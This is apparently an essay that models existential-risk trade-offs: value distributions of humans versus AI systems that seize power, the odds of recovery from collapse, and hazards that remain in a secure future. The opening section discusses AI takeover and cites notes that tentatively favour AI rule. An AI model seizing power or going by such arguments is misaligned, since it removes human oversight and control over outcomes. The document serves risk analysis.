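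But the comparison should cover only those who would actually seize power. Suppose we score how good someone's values are, and that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while AI scores follow one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 seize power, those humans score 26 on average and those AI systems score 14. So even if AI systems have better values on average, the ones that seize power can be worse rulers than the humans who would, because AI values vary more.

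According to the notes, however, whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its respect for rules than on the quality of its goals, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that its goals were bad. The notes tentatively favour AI rule. One commenter objects that systems trained by trial and error often learn goals very different from the ones their trainers intended. Another cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65 percent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 37 percent for people, but adds that AI models have nothing to lose in such games.

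### A collapse from which civilisation recovers

If civilisation could recover from a catastrophe, the catastrophe would be a transient state. Suppose a collapsed world returns to today's state at a rate ρ (the Greek letter rho) and goes extinct at a rate ε (epsilon). Ignoring the value of life during the collapse,

K = q·V, where q = ρ / (ρ + ε)

Here q is the chance of recovery. The loss from a collapse is then (1 − q)·V, so with a 90 percent chance of recovery, preventing a collapse is worth only a tenth as much as preventing extinction. The condition for jumping ahead becomes

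h·(1 − q)·V > u

The table applies this to the example chain, with every catastrophe replaced by a collapse and the same chance of recovery each time.

| Chance of recovery, q | Chance of eventually reaching the secure future | W needed to justify the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 75 |
| 50% | 84.2% | 175 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 975 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 9,975 |
| 100% | 100% | Never worthwhile |

If recovery is certain, the world eventually reaches the secure future whatever happens, so skipping part of today's life gains nothing.

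Each collapse could also be harder to recover from than the last, for instance because earlier civilisations had used up the easiest fuels. If the chance of recovery were 90 percent after the first collapse, 60 percent after the second, 30 percent after the third and zero after that, the chance of reaching the secure future would be 93.7 percent, compared with 96.4 percent if the chance of recovery stayed constant. The difference is small because most runs of the chain have no more than one collapse.

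It matters more which catastrophes allow recovery. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, but a hostile AI that had taken over might never let them. Suppose the chance of recovery is 90 percent for catastrophes in today's state and zero for those in the advanced AI state. Skipping today's state is then worthwhile only if W is above 1,200, while the threshold for skipping the advanced AI state is still 200. If W is 500, the world should take its time before building advanced AI and hurry to safety afterwards. If both catastrophes were permanent, the case for hurrying would be stronger in today's state.

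Recovery time matters to anyone who discounts the future. Jehn (2024) describes three transitions that survivors might have to repeat: from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to pre-industrial society, and then to industry. He warns that estimates of the time required are very rough, and that the time depends on how far society falls and what counts as recovery.

Suppose recovery takes 1,000 years on average, with a 0.01 percent chance of extinction each year until then. Without discounting, a collapsed world keeps 91 percent of the original future's value. A discount rate of 0.1 percent a year lowers this to 48 percent, and a rate of 2 percent lowers it to 5 percent. Someone should therefore treat such a collapse as mostly a delay if they don't discount, but as almost equivalent to extinction if they discount at 2 percent.

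According to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, some researchers think preventing collapse or improving the chance of recovery should be a top priority, and others don't. Both views could be reasonable, because raising the chance of recovery from 90 to 99 percent makes a collapse only a tenth as bad.

The evidence is too weak to choose between those figures. A comment on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* says that comparing AI with other dangers would require knowing, among other things, the yearly risk of catastrophes of different sizes, how hard it would be to recover from each, and how hard it would be to flourish after recovering. Celia Blanco and her colleagues have modeled collapse and recovery, but Universe Today's report on their work, *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*, notes that many of the variables are well beyond current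 knowledge.

### Can a good future be permanent?

The secure future may not be absorbing either. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that humanity's path will end one day, even if it lasts until the sun burns out. If a hazard δ (delta) remains in the secure future and life there is worth w a year, the lump sum becomes

W = w/δ

Catastrophe is then certain eventually, at any pace, so only the expected value can help anyone choose between paths.

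| Remaining hazard per year | W if life is worth 2 a year | W if life is worth 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 40 | 200 |

Jumping out of today's state is still worthwhile only if W is above 75, and jumping out of the advanced AI state only if W is above 200. The good future doesn't have to be perfectly safe to be worth reaching sooner. But if life in the good future is worth only 2 a year and the hazard is still 1 percent, jumping out of the advanced AI state gains nothing, because life is no better or safer than before.

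The secure future could also fail by slipping back into danger, perhaps because a treaty broke down. Suppose life in the secure future is worth 10 a year and the world slips back into the advanced AI state at 1 percent a year. From there it returns to safety four times in five, so it has an average of five secure periods instead of one. W is 5,200, compared with 1,000 if every failure led straight to catastrophe.

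Spreading out could reduce the remaining hazard. Arepo, who models how civilisation might move between levels of technology, assumes that the risk to humanity as a whole falls as the number of isolated settlements rises. He defines an interstellar civilisation as one that has self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, or has gained existential security in some other way.

Suppose each settlement has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and survivors elsewhere replace lost settlements one at a time, taking ten years on average for each. A civilisation with one settlement lasts 100 years on average, one with two lasts 650 years, and one with three about 2,500.

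These figures assume that disasters strike each settlement independently. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year of a misaligned AI striking them all, that future would last at most 1,000 years on average, however many settlements it had. At a value of 10 a year, it would be worth at most 10,000, which is still far above both thresholds. Reaching it sooner could therefore be worthwhile, even though it would almost certainly not last.
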